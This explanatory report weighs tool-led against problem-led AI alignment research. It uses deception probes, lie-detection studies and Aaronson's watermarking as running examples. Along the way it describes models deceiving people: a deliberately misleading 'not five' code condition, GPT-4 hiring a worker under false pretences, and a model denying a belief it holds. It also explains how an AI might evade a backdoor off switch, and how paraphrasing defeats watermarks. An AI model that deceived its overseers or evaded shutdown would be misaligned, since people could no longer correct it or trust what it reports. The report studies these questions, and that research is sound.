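# Tool-led alignment research: whether to start from the methods one already has

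## What it means to start from a tool

Tool-led alignment research starts with a method the researcher already knows well and looks for a part of the alignment problem that the method can address. The alignment problem is how to make AI systems, including ones more capable than the people overseeing them, reliably do what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good way to begin. Much of the disagreement is about how a simplified problem relates to the one it stands in for, and most of the terms for describing that relation come from mathematics.

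### The alignment problem and its hardest form

*Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* defines alignment more briefly, as ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. The piece, by Lau and Irving, is the write-up of a talk that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave in October 2025. Lau and Irving add that this definition leaves much unspecified, including which humans, in which domains, and what "want" means. Their hard case is superintelligence, meaning systems that work faster than people, are harder to interpret than today's models and have better heuristics than people in many domains, while human intelligence stays roughly fixed.

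With most technology, engineers try something, watch it fail and repair it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this process breaks down for very capable AI systems. Directly observing whether such a system takes harmful actions when it can would require giving it the opportunity, and by then the harm may be done. Alignment researchers therefore measure proxies, such as honesty tests or signals from inside a model, and must judge how far the results apply to a system they cannot safely try out. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) points out that researchers also lack examples of highly capable misaligned models, which may be what they most want to catch.

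### Two ends of a range

In this debate, a tool is a method that a researcher can already use well, with known ways to get results and check them. Complexity theory is one example. Another is the probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text. A tool-led researcher starts with such a method and looks for a part of the problem it can address. A problem-led researcher starts with the part they judge decisive, then looks for a tool or builds one.

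The contrast is older than AI. In *Problem-Centering vs. Means-Centering in Science*, the psychologist Abraham Maslow (1946) listed "fitting problems to techniques rather than vice-versa" among the mistakes that overemphasizing method encourages. Maslow meant this as a criticism, but this report uses "tool-led" as a neutral term.

A researcher skilled with probes might come to work on detecting deception in future AI systems in two ways. In the tool-led version of the project, the researcher asks which alignment questions a classifier on activations might answer, and settles on deception. In the problem-led version, the researcher first decides that undetected deception is the decisive danger, then asks what would expose it, and may end up with a method unrelated to probes.

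Most real projects fall somewhere in between. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), from a team that studies the insides of models, describes a middle position. The team picks problems that matter for advanced AI going well, and favours those that suit its members' skills. It then tries the simplest methods first, even if that means just reading what a model writes. It measures progress on a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that is meant to track a goal nobody can test yet.

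### From future deception to labelled sentences

A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can supply labelled examples of deception by systems that do not exist. The researcher turns to sentences.

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, set an early pattern. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. For most topics, they made the false statements by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They fed each statement to a language model, recorded its activations and trained a small neural network on them to classify the statements as true or false. They tested the network each time on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the language model.

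Later researchers kept the sentences and changed the labels. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) builds on a design in which the same statement appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction came before the statement. It gets no activations from the last five tokens (words or pieces of words), so that it cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true. The label now records whether the model was instructed to deceive. The researchers write the statements, so the model does not choose what to say.

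The researcher wanted to detect something different again. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, define a lie more simply, as a statement the model asserts but believes to be false. They take the model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. This definition separates lies from honest errors, but it doesn't require an aim to mislead anyone.

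### Reduction and its direction

Call the original problem A and the simplified one B. In computer science, A reduces to B when a solution to B yields a solution to A. For example, testing whether a number is prime reduces to factoring it, because the factors show whether it is prime. But just knowing that a number is not prime doesn't give you its factors.

The direction of a reduction determines whether solving one problem also solves the other. If A reduces to B, solving B also solves A, so B must be at least as hard as A, apart from the work of translating between them. If only B reduces to A, someone can solve B completely and still not know how to solve A. The probe researcher can easily get this backwards. A perfect detector of deception in future systems would presumably also sort today's labelled lies, provided they are real lies, so sorting the sentences reduces to detecting deception.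 But the researcher needs to show that detecting deception reduces to sorting the sentences.

The mathematician George Polya treated reduction more loosely than computer scientists do but, for practical purposes, more fully. *How to Solve It*, his guide to mathematical problem-solving first published in 1945, calls a problem auxiliary when someone takes it up in the hope that it will help with another. For example, to solve x⁴ − 13x² + 36 = 0, one can substitute y = x² and solve y² − 13y + 36 = 0. The answers y = 4 and y = 9 give x = ±2 and x = ±3. The two problems are equivalent because solving either one solves the other, and Polya calls this step a convertible reduction. In a unilateral reduction, which carries more risk, the new problem is either more or less ambitious than the original. A computer scientist would not call the step a reduction if the new problem were less ambitious.

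Solving a less ambitious problem first can still help with the original. To find the diagonal of a box with edges a, b and c, Polya starts with the diagonal of a rectangle, which is the box with c set to zero. Pythagoras's theorem gives √(a² + b²). Applying the theorem again, to that diagonal and the remaining edge, gives √(a² + b² + c²). The solution uses both the result and the method of the easier problem, but getting from the easier problem to the original took a further idea, and Polya says that this needs some luck. Working on the easier problem also takes time away from the original.

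### Four relations, and where the lie detector fits

In his checklist for someone who is stuck, Polya suggests trying a more general problem, part of the problem, a more specific problem or an analogous one. These correspond closely to four ways B can relate to A.

| Relation of B to A | Polya's suggestion | If someone solves B | If B proves impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | A more general problem | A is solved | A may have another solution |
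| Necessary part | A part of the problem | One component of A is in place | A is impossible too |
| Special case | A more special problem | A is solved for those cases | A has no fully general solution |
| Only similar | An analogous problem | Nothing follows, though the method may help | Nothing follows |

To show that the tool is sufficient, the researcher would have to argue roughly that we can train a probe to detect whether a model believes what it asserts, then read the probe while asking the future system whether it is pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. Smith and colleagues sketch an interrogation of this kind. Cooney and colleagues call the underlying ambition the "strong hope", which is that detectors will be good enough to support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. They contrast it with a "weak hope", in which a detector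 is one of several auditing aids and a moderate signal is enough.

The argument holds only if a probe trained on labelled sentences also works on systems that learned to lie in some other way. Cooney and colleagues tested a version of this on current models. A probe trained on true and false statements under honest and deceptive instructions had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on models prompted to lie. On models the team had trained to lie, it scored 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The system must also be aware of its own goal. Cooney and colleagues think someone could probably train a model with misaligned goals that it is not aware enough of to report, and even a flawless lie detector would not reveal those goals.

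Smith and colleagues observe that deception requires the ability to knowingly claim something false. But an overseer might detect deception without detecting falsehoods, for example by reading the deceiver's written reasoning.

A better candidate is the ability to tell a system that is mistaken from one that knows better, because the two can give the same answer word for word. Al Zami and colleagues wrote the same denial of knowledge into every reply, then compared activations on questions a model could answer with activations on questions nobody could answer. The resulting measure separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third, and not on a fourth. Even if it had worked on all four, it would not have shown what a system meant to achieve by its denial.

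Sorting the labelled sentences solves a special case of the problem if the lies among them are real strategic deception, even if they come from weaker models and simpler settings. Smith and colleagues give reasons to check whether they are. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be responding by reflex. By strategic deception they mean something more like a poker player's bluff, which depends on the player's view of what the opponent will think. Role-play makes this kind of deception harder to identify. When a test prompt cast Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as an agent hiding a security breach from the President, the model wrote stage directions for its own character, which suggests that it treated the exercise as fiction. Sentences that a model produces when told to "pretend you are a deceptive person" may also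 be fiction.

Cooney and colleagues built examples that are more plausibly lies. They trained a model to believe that its user is a woman. The model used feminine forms when translating the user's sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender. They acknowledge that this approach is circular, because confirming that the model holds the hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The only test cases anyone can build this way are therefore lies that some method can already expose.

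The sentence in the hydrogen example is false, like many lies, but nobody is using it to mislead anyone. An honest mistake is also false without being deceptive, and a carefully chosen truth can deceive. A probe can therefore score well by tracking something that only accompanies lies in the data. In one set of test questions that Al Zami and colleagues used, 125 of the 139 lies by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B were denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denied knowledge, without looking inside the model, was enough to rank a lie above an honest answer about 92% of the time.

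A method developed for one problem sometimes works on a similar one. Natarajan and colleagues took a probe trained on simple facts and tested it on ten richer sets of deceptive and honest replies. Its chance of ranking a deceptive reply above an honest one was 0.984 on a set where prompts had explicitly told the model to lie. On a set where the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew, that chance was 0.374, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

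### Substitution and declared simplification

Problem substitution is solving an easier, similar problem while believing that one is working on the original. The mistake is about how the two problems are related, regardless of how well the easier one is solved. It is not quite the same as streetlighting, the critics' word for working where progress is easy rather than where the answer is likely to lie, because a person can do that knowingly.

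Azaria and Mitchell's stated aim was to flag inaccurate statements before users trusted them, although they put "lying" in their title. True and false sentences are sensible material for that aim, so Azaria and Mitchell did not substitute one problem for another. A later reader would be making that substitution if they took the 71% to 83% accuracy as progress on strategic deception without asking how detecting false statements bears on it.

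An openly declared simplification can involve the same sentences, probe and scores. Lau and Irving compare such simplifications to the physicist's spherical cow, a deliberately wrong model that isolates one feature of a messy system. They ask researchers to state what each formal version of a problem captures and what it misses. Smith and colleagues do this when they consider detecting known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. They expect falsehoods to be much easier to elicit, but note that researchers must still establish what a model believes and that role-play remains as awkward as before.

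Substitution can happen over several steps. Polya warns that replacing a condition with a narrower one loses solutions, that replacing it with a wider one lets in irrelevant solutions, and that doing one after the other can mean losing track of the original altogether. The probe researcher runs the same risk. Replacing deception with knowingly false assertion narrows the target by dropping every case in which a system misleads with true statements, and widens it by letting in falsehoods that a model states without aiming to mislead anyone. Then replacing knowingly false assertion with false sentences lets in every honest mistake as well. Each step looks small, and Polya's remedy is to compare each new condition with the original before going on.

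## The case for starting where progress is possible

Polya advises checking each easier version of a problem against the original. This stops a researcher from drifting, but it doesn't settle where to begin. People who defend beginning with a tool give several reasons, and one can accept some and reject others.

### A problem needs an attack

In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming drew on thirty years at Bell Laboratories to try to explain why so few able scientists do important work. Part of his answer was that a problem is important only if someone has a reasonable attack on it, meaning a concrete way to begin that has some chance of making progress. He said that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were not important by this standard. Any of them would have been worth a fortune, but nobody at Bell Laboratories worked on them because nobody knew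 how to start.

By Hamming's standard, a problem can become important overnight when someone finds a method, even though the consequences of solving it haven't changed. Tool-led researchers can also use this standard to answer the charge that they work on minor questions. A proof that no superintelligent system will ever act against its developers' intentions would matter enormously, but Hamming would not have called finding one an important problem if nobody had a way to attack it.

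But Hamming's main complaint was about scientists who avoid important problems. At lunch with the chemists at Bell Laboratories, he asked what the important problems of their field were, then which of those they were working on, and finally why they were working on something else. The best scientists, he said, keep ten or twenty important problems in mind while they look for an attack, and drop everything else when they find one.

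Critics of tool-led research can cite Hamming too. His condition, that a researcher must have a reasonable attack on a problem, excludes grand problems that nobody can begin on, but it doesn't make every problem with a known method worth doing. A researcher who is skilled with probes and wants to detect deception meets it only if probes are a reasonable way to attack that problem, and not just a good way to sort labelled sentences.

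### Something outside the researcher

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who works mainly on quantum computing, has explained why it matters so much to have a way to attack a problem. He had known the people worried about AI since about 2006 but kept his distance until 2022, when he took a year's leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), he said he had held back because progress in any science requires experiments, or at least observations, or a rigorous mathematical theory. Without one of these, he argued, researchers can't tell when they have taken a wrong turn, and they may end up working on whatever the field's influential figures call important.

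Aaronson said on the alignment podcast AXRP in 2023 that quantum computing had a theory decades before it had interesting experiments. Deep learning has vast amounts of data but almost no theory to explain its successes. Alignment had neither theory nor data for decades. He advises a field in that position to work on a piece of the problem for which one or the other exists.

His case study is string theory, which aims at a unified account of physics but lacks both a full mathematical definition and experiments that bear directly on its questions. Physicists have still achieved a surprising amount by studying better-defined fragments, such as AdS/CFT, a proposed equivalence between certain theories of gravity and certain quantum theories without gravity. The example supports the claim that studying part of a problem yields results. It gives less assurance that those results serve the original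 aim, because "AdS" refers to a kind of spacetime that curves differently from ours.

By 2022 Aaronson thought alignment researchers finally had data to work with. Systems such as GPT-3 were too weak to endanger civilization, but people could misuse them, and researchers could test which safeguards worked. In his post *Reform AI Alignment* (November 2022), he borrowed the names of two branches of Judaism to describe the resulting split. "Orthodox" researchers, whom he associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw little value in safety research on existing systems, while "Reform" researchers, including Aaronson, saw it as one of the few ways to get feedback from the world. On a slide in a May 2023 talk of the same name, he summarized the position as "start where you can make progress!"

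### From today's systems to dangerous ones

Feedback about GPT-3 helps with alignment only if something connects GPT-3 to the systems people fear. Aaronson offers an analogy with P versus NP, the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Nobody knows how far researchers are from an answer. But Aaronson, who wrote a 120-page survey of their attempts, told Filan that they have already solved a series of problems that, as far as he can tell, any route to the answer would have to pass through.

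In the language of reductions, this is a claim that the solved problems are necessary parts of the original. Aaronson makes the same claim about language models when he asks how we could align a superhuman system if we can't stop a chatbot from giving out bomb-making instructions. He is right that failing with the chatbot would be a bad sign for aligning superintelligence, but succeeding might just mean that the chatbot was the easy case.

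Aaronson also argues that if today's systems develop continuously into dangerous ones, today's safeguards should develop similarly into the ones we will need. If dangerous systems won't develop that way, he argues, there may be less to worry about. This second claim is weak, because a system just as dangerous could arise by a route we can learn little about from today's models.

The first half depends on how deception develops. Aaronson expects it to grow gradually, like other abilities, so that AI systems will deceive clumsily before they deceive well. His example from early 2023 is a model asked to write a sorting program that treated the number five differently without a reader of the code noticing. The model wrote a condition called "not five" that was true exactly when the number was five. Aaronson thought it was about as good at deceit as a preschooler. He expected researchers to encounter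 models that deceive like an older child next, and to learn from each stage. He also mentioned a test in which evaluators had got GPT-4 to hire a human worker under false pretences.

Aaronson agrees that the situation would sound hopeless if the change were abrupt instead, with harmless-looking systems suddenly turning out to have been plotting all along. He works on the gradual scenario partly because he finds it more plausible and partly because work can help there. The second reason persuades only people who think nothing done now could help in the abrupt scenario, and his opponents don't think that.

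In a comment on Aaronson's post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo agreed that people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback, and gave this as a main reason for pessimism. But he asked what, concretely, researchers could learn from the failures of an image generator such as DALL-E about aligning an agent that might be deceiving its overseers. Someone who accepts Aaronson's rule could even draw the opposite conclusion from it, that if researchers cannot safely experiment on superhuman agents, experiments on weaker systems may not supply the missing feedback, and the field needs a mathematical theory instead.

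The premise that AI deception will emerge gradually is easier to defend than the conclusion that methods for catching early, clumsy deceivers will also catch skilled ones. Early deceivers would give researchers real cases to study, but researchers learn only from the deceptions they notice.

### Methods as the unit of progress

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth accused most safety researchers of choosing easy problems over ones that are plausibly bottlenecks to human survival. Defenders of tractability (how much progress a given amount of work is likely to bring) respond partly by asking how anyone knows which problems are the bottlenecks.

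Theorists have produced different lists of the core difficulties of alignment. In 2022 Paul Christiano, one of the field's best-known theorists, answered Yudkowsky's list with 27 points of disagreement. If the lists conflict, most of them must be wrong somewhere, and a researcher who insists on working only from one list may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. Defenders of tractability regard this stubbornness as a failure just as common as streetlighting, and cite as an example the attention that alignment researchers once gave to decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose.

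They also object that many entries on such lists are not problems anyone can work on directly. "Nobody knows what is going on inside large neural networks", for example, only describes a gap in knowledge. By contrast, researchers can work directly on unlearning, which means editing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. They can try a method, test the result and find out if it failed. On this view, progress means finding methods that solve well-defined problems and would also be useful in a plan for aligning much more capable systems. Making a simplifying assumption or solving an easier version first is then an ordinary part of problem-solving, though researchers still have to solve the harder version later unless alignment turns out to be easy.

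The argument depends heavily on the requirement that the method be useful in such a plan. Researchers must therefore revise their view of a problem's relevance as readily as their view of its tractability, and change direction when either drops. Defenders of tractability approve of the decision by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to move away from studying models' internals, both because other plans had begun to look more promising and because explaining enough of a model's thinking looked too hard.

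Disagreement about the core problems weakens the case for putting all effort into one of them, but it is much weaker evidence in favour of any particular tractable problem. If nobody knows what the bottlenecks are, we can't tell whether unlearning relieves one. Defenders of tool-led research also concede that academic publishing rewards finished results and encourages authors to exaggerate how realistic their assumptions are. They would rather change those rewards, for example by paying more to researchers whose progress is hard to show at a conference, than tell technically skilled people to stop using their skills.

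### The first link of a long chain

If the hard parts of alignment need ideas far beyond anyone's present reach, nobody can work on those parts yet, and somebody has to develop intermediate ideas first. Nobody can predict which current work will provide the first of these.

The usual example is the history of language models. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which was a much larger version of GPT-2. GPT-2 used the transformer, a network design that developed out of earlier work on translation. None of these steps looked like a plan for building a general-purpose assistant. Aaronson told Filan that GPT also needed modern graphics processors and the text that people had put on the internet. Hardly anyone in 2014 could have foreseen this sequence.

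On this argument, researchers should do tool-led work even though most of it will lead nowhere, because they can't tell beforehand which part will be useful. They should also keep checking whether they can now make progress on the hard parts of the problem.

The illustration makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because it traces a chain of work back from a success and leaves out the chains that failed. Each step in the chain also had its own measure, such as how well a model predicted text, and better scores generally meant more useful models. Alignment researchers don't know that better scores on their measures mean better-aligned models. It also matters less if capabilities researchers find the answer late, whereas alignment researchers need theirs before very capable systems arrive. The argument is a good reply to a demand that every project show its place in a finished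 plan, but it gives no reason to prefer one tractable project to another.

### A break-even calculation

All the arguments so far involve a trade-off between a better chance of success and a weaker connection to the original problem. A simple calculation with invented numbers makes this trade-off explicit.

Suppose that a direct attempt on the original problem succeeds with probability 0.02, and that a tool-led attempt on a simplified problem succeeds with probability 0.5. Let *c* be the carry-over chance, the probability that a success on the simplified problem helps solve the original one. To keep the calculation simple, count "helps" as "solves". The tool-led attempt then solves the original problem with probability 0.5 × *c*, and it is the better bet when

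0.5 × *c* > 0.02, or *c* > 0.04.

The threshold is the direct chance divided by the tool-led chance. Here it is 0.04, so a researcher who starts with the tool can be wrong about the connection 24 times in 25 and still break even. If direct attempts have only a 0.001 chance of success, the threshold falls to 0.002. If they have a 0.1 chance, it rises to 0.2.

The calculation implicitly makes four assumptions that favour the tool: the two attempts require the same resources, a solution is worth the same however it is reached, a failed direct attempt teaches nothing, and a success that doesn't carry over does no harm. Whether the last assumption holds depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Lau and Irving describe two possible worlds. In "Basinland", partial solutions add up, because training tends to bring a nearly aligned system into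 full alignment. In "Adversaria", a capable system exploits any gap that remains, and a partial solution can be dangerous because it creates a false sense of security. If each success that fails to carry over does damage equal to a tenth of the value of a full solution, perhaps by persuading a company to release a system it should have held back, the break-even value of *c* rises from 0.04 to about 0.13.

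The comparison also depends on the number of teams. If ten teams make direct attempts, each with an independent 0.02 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.18. If all ten work on the simplified problem instead, one of them will almost certainly solve it, but if that problem is unconnected with the original, it is unconnected for every team. Their joint chance of solving the original therefore stays close to *c*, which must exceed about 0.18 for the simplified problem to be the better choice. Using the tool can therefore be the better choice for one researcher without being the better choice for a whole field.

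Researchers can estimate the 0.5 from how their method has done on similar problems, but the 0.02 is mostly guesswork. Nobody can measure *c*, because that would require a record of simplified problems whose originals were later solved, and the original problem in alignment is still unsolved. Researchers who disagree about whether to start from a tool often agree that it will produce results but disagree about *c*.

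Aaronson has also been on the other side of this disagreement. Christiano, a former student of his, was trying to formalize heuristic arguments, which make a mathematical claim plausible without proving it. Christiano hoped to use them to explain why an AI system behaves as it does. Aaronson told Filan that he would love to work on the question even if it had no bearing on AI, but that Christiano had always seen a stronger connection to alignment than he himself did. Aaronson thought success might help alignment but might also help make AI more capable.

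### Watermarking as a test

Aaronson's main project at OpenAI shows what a familiar tool can produce, though it didn't begin with the tool OpenAI had in mind. The company's staff had recruited him by pointing to a 1990 theorem called IP = PSPACE. According to the theorem, a weak verifier can check the answers of an all-powerful but untrustworthy prover by asking a clever series of questions, for any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They hoped for something similar with a human as the verifier and an AI system as the prover. The same hope also inspired debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue before a human judge.

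Aaronson could never make this more than an analogy. An alien could use the theorem to prove to us that White has a winning strategy in chess, because "White wins" has an exact mathematical definition. The proof works by rewriting that definition in terms of polynomials. Nobody has a comparable definition of what it means for an AI system to be good to people, though Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, kept asking Aaronson for one.

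He got unstuck by asking how people would misuse GPT. In the lecture he says he wanted a project that OpenAI could deploy in a current system, that addressed a real safety worry, and that theoretical computer science could contribute to. He had feared that no project would meet all three conditions, but watermarking did. Most of the misuses he could think of, including cheating on essays, mass propaganda and impersonation, depended on hiding that a machine had written the text.

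The project lies between the two ends of the range because Aaronson chose the target before the technique, but considered only targets that his techniques might reach.

A language model writes by repeatedly computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. Aaronson's scheme replaces the random draw with one that only looks random. It uses a secret key to turn each candidate token *i*, together with the few tokens before it, into a number *rᵢ* between 0 and 1. It then picks the token for which *rᵢ* raised to the power 1/*pᵢ* is largest, where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives that token.

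Suppose that one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, and that the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.9. The first scores 0.5 to the power 1.11, or about 0.46. The second scores 0.9 to the power 10, or about 0.35, and loses. If its number were 0.95, it would score about 0.60 and win. An improbable token needs a number very close to 1 to win. The numbers look uniformly random to anyone without the key, and one can prove that each token then comes up with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the watermark does not reduce the quality of the text.

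Someone with the key can recompute each token's *r* from the text, without the prompt or the model. The detector sums ln(1/(1 − *r*)) over all the tokens. Each token contributes 1 on average in text written without the key, and more in watermarked text, because the scheme favours tokens with large *r*. When the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, for example, the average contribution is 1.5.

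The gap becomes unmistakable over enough tokens. Aaronson proved that the number needed grows as (1/δ²) × log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token (how uncertain the model was about what to write next) and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the length of text needed. A list of prime numbers is almost impossible to watermark, because each next token is almost fully determined.

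This is the kind of feedback that Aaronson's rule requires. The theorem can be proved or disproved, and a prototype can produce results that contradict it. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype that gave a reasonable signal from a few hundred tokens. It is also clear where the method fails. Inserting or deleting a few words leaves most of the signal intact, but asking another model to paraphrase the text removes it. So does writing in one language and translating into another, or, as Aaronson pointed out in his 2023 slides, telling the model to put "pineapple" between every two words and then deleting the pineapples.

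At the time of those slides, OpenAI had not deployed the prototype. In August 2024, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the tool had been ready for about a year and that the company was still debating whether to release it, partly for fear of losing users. That October, Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a related watermark it had put into its chatbot, Gemini, so the idea was evidently practical. But Aaronson had warned Filan that any safeguard helps only if developers are willing to use it, and that people running their own models could leave it out.

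Watermarking did little for alignment in the sense of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A model that writes a student's essay is doing what the student intends, and the watermark helps a third party, the teacher, detect this. It would reveal nothing about a system with aims of its own. Aaronson's case for watermarking rested on misuse, and if preventing misuse was the goal, he did not substitute an easier problem for the one he meant to solve. Only someone who counted the theorem as progress on controlling deceptive systems would be making that mistake. In the break-even calculation, watermarking has a high chance of success and a carry-over chance close to zero, so its value lies in helping to prevent misuse.

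The same skills did lead Aaronson to an idea closer to alignment. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed how to plant a backdoor in certain shallow neural networks, so that a secret input triggers whatever behaviour the planter chose. Even someone who can see every parameter cannot find the backdoor without solving a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable. Some people took this as bad news for safety, but Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off switch that an AI system could not find and remove from itself.

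He and Filan quickly found problems with the proposal. The system could train a successor without the backdoor, although it would then have to align that successor with itself. It could also add a rule never to carry out the shutdown command. Neither the proof for deep networks nor the off switch existed when they spoke. Unlike watermarking, though, the proposal at least concerns a system that resists its overseers.

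### Inviting people with other tools

One researcher's tool may not fit any important part of the problem. A funder can respond by recruiting people with many different tools, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has built its Alignment Project around that idea. The project supports research on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. *Our priority research areas* divides these questions by academic discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own, so an economist or a learning theorist can begin with a question in familiar terms.

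The project started in July 2025 with over £15 million. In February 2026, the UK government announced that the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60. Its current page, *The Alignment Project*, lists over £27 million in awards to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The Institute had planned a second round for summer 2026, but according to the page, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year.

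Two of the grants illustrate this approach. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying mechanism and information design, the study of how rules and information shape what people do, to the control of AI systems. One of their topics, a developer's ability to decide what an AI system remembers and forgets, has no close human counterpart. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Today's methods can settle on any of many solutions, and it is hard to predict which. The team will test whether better prediction also lets them steer training towards aligned solutions. The method could predict results very well and still not make steering possible, so it matters that the Institute lists steering as part of the project.

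The selection process provides some protection against choosing projects that have a method but no relevant problem to apply it to. Reviewers judged relevance as well as feasibility, and the Institute's staff helped shortlisted applicants explain more clearly how their work would make a difference.

Irving argues for recruiting so widely because a few new ideas might be enough. Lau and Irving write that many problems in theoretical computer science went from hopeless to manageable after a single conceptual advance. Public-key cryptography, for example, lets strangers communicate securely and rests on the observation that some operations are easy to carry out and hard to reverse. Alignment has received only a few thousand person-years of work, most of it on a handful of approaches, so an outsider has a better chance of finding a new idea there than in a mature field.

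The same reasoning supports the simplified models, or "spherical cows", that Lau and Irving recommend. A complexity theorist's model of machine learning may capture which problems are tractable without explaining why training works as well as it does. A learning theorist may study an ideal form of inference that real training only approximates. Both kinds of model can still yield proofs, and researchers can then check whether the insights hold in a real system. Irving expects a genuine obstacle in the theory to appear somewhere in practice too.

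The examples from computer science are encouraging but selective, since the problems that no new idea has transformed are less memorable. Cryptographers also had a precise definition of a secure system. Aaronson couldn't use IP = PSPACE because alignment lacked such a definition, and a new idea in alignment might have to supply the definition as well as the solution. Lau and Irving accept that all of the bets may fail. They would still value evidence that alignment is fundamentally hard, because governments and companies could act on it.

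Irving has since made a larger bet of the same kind. He is a cofounder and the chief scientist of Resolution. Researchers from the Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of learning theory to alignment, formed the organization in 2026. In a summary of his interview with Tom Reed of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Irving calls theory dramatically underexplored, because AI companies have done so well by trial and error. He thinks a theoretical result could be useful even if it fell well short of proving a system safe. It might show that one family of algorithms works and that another meets a particular obstacle, so companies would know what to scale up and what to abandon. Resolution has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, several times the size of the Alignment Project. Of this, $52 million depends on hiring and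 on how much computing power the work needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

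## The case for starting from the hardest part

Irving's recruiting plan works only if outsiders' tools apply to a part of the problem that matters. Problem-led researchers doubt this will happen unless someone first works out which parts matter. They think that alignment has a few core difficulties, that any plan that leaves these unresolved will fail, and that most people in the field are working on something else.

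Problem-led researchers object to choosing a problem because it suits an available tool, but they don't object to tools as such. Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect catastrophe, that he doesn't care what methodology anyone uses, as long as it gives good reason to believe that a powerful AI system won't kill everyone.

### Looking where the light is

Critics of tool-led research take the word "streetlighting" from a joke about a drunk man searching for his keys under a streetlight. He tells a policeman who is helping him look that he lost them in the park, but is searching here because this is where the light is.

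John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* with the joke about a man who lost his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on a shared framework and then move faster. By December 2024 he had concluded that a framework was forming around the easy problems, and that the large majority of AI safety researchers and activists were searching under the streetlight.

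Wentworth takes this conclusion as given. He says that arguing it project by project would take hundreds of pages, so he refers readers to earlier essays by himself and others. His post therefore explains how a field could end up streetlighting, but readers need other evidence to decide whether alignment research has.

The joke also leaves out that alignment researchers don't know where a solution is. The drunk knows that his keys are in the park, so he has no chance of finding them under the light. For the researchers, searching under the light makes sense if there is some chance that a solution is there and almost no chance of finding anything in the dark.

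### Alice, Bob and their funders

Wentworth's main explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check for themselves. In the standard example, an AI guarding a diamond might protect it or might tamper with the camera so that a stolen diamond still seems to be there. After a few months, Alice understands much better why ELK is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance.

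Bob spends the same months on debate between AI systems. He has small but tangible results and feels he is making progress, so he stays and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any probable bottleneck, but that is very hard to measure.

Wentworth's account does not depend on anyone being lazy or dishonest. He also concedes that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones, because the mechanism he describes favours easy work whether or not it is valuable.

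The effect matters for the break-even calculation, in which a tool-led project with an even chance of success needed a carry-over chance of 0.04. Suppose 200 researchers start tool-led projects. Half the projects have a real connection to the original problem and a carry-over chance of 0.2. The other half have no connection and a carry-over chance of zero, so the average is 0.1, well above the threshold. Suppose also that connected projects are harder, so 10% produce results during each grant, compared with 50% of unconnected projects. Funders renew only projects with results.

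| | Connected projects | Unconnected projects | Share producing results | Average carry-over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | | 0.10 |
| After one grant | 10 | 50 | 30% | 0.033 |
| After two grants | 1 | 25 | 43% | 0.008 |

The average falls below the threshold after a single grant. Meanwhile, a larger share of projects produces results, so a funder who counts results will think the field is improving. A researcher who estimates the carry-over chance from how promising the field looked at the start will be badly wrong.

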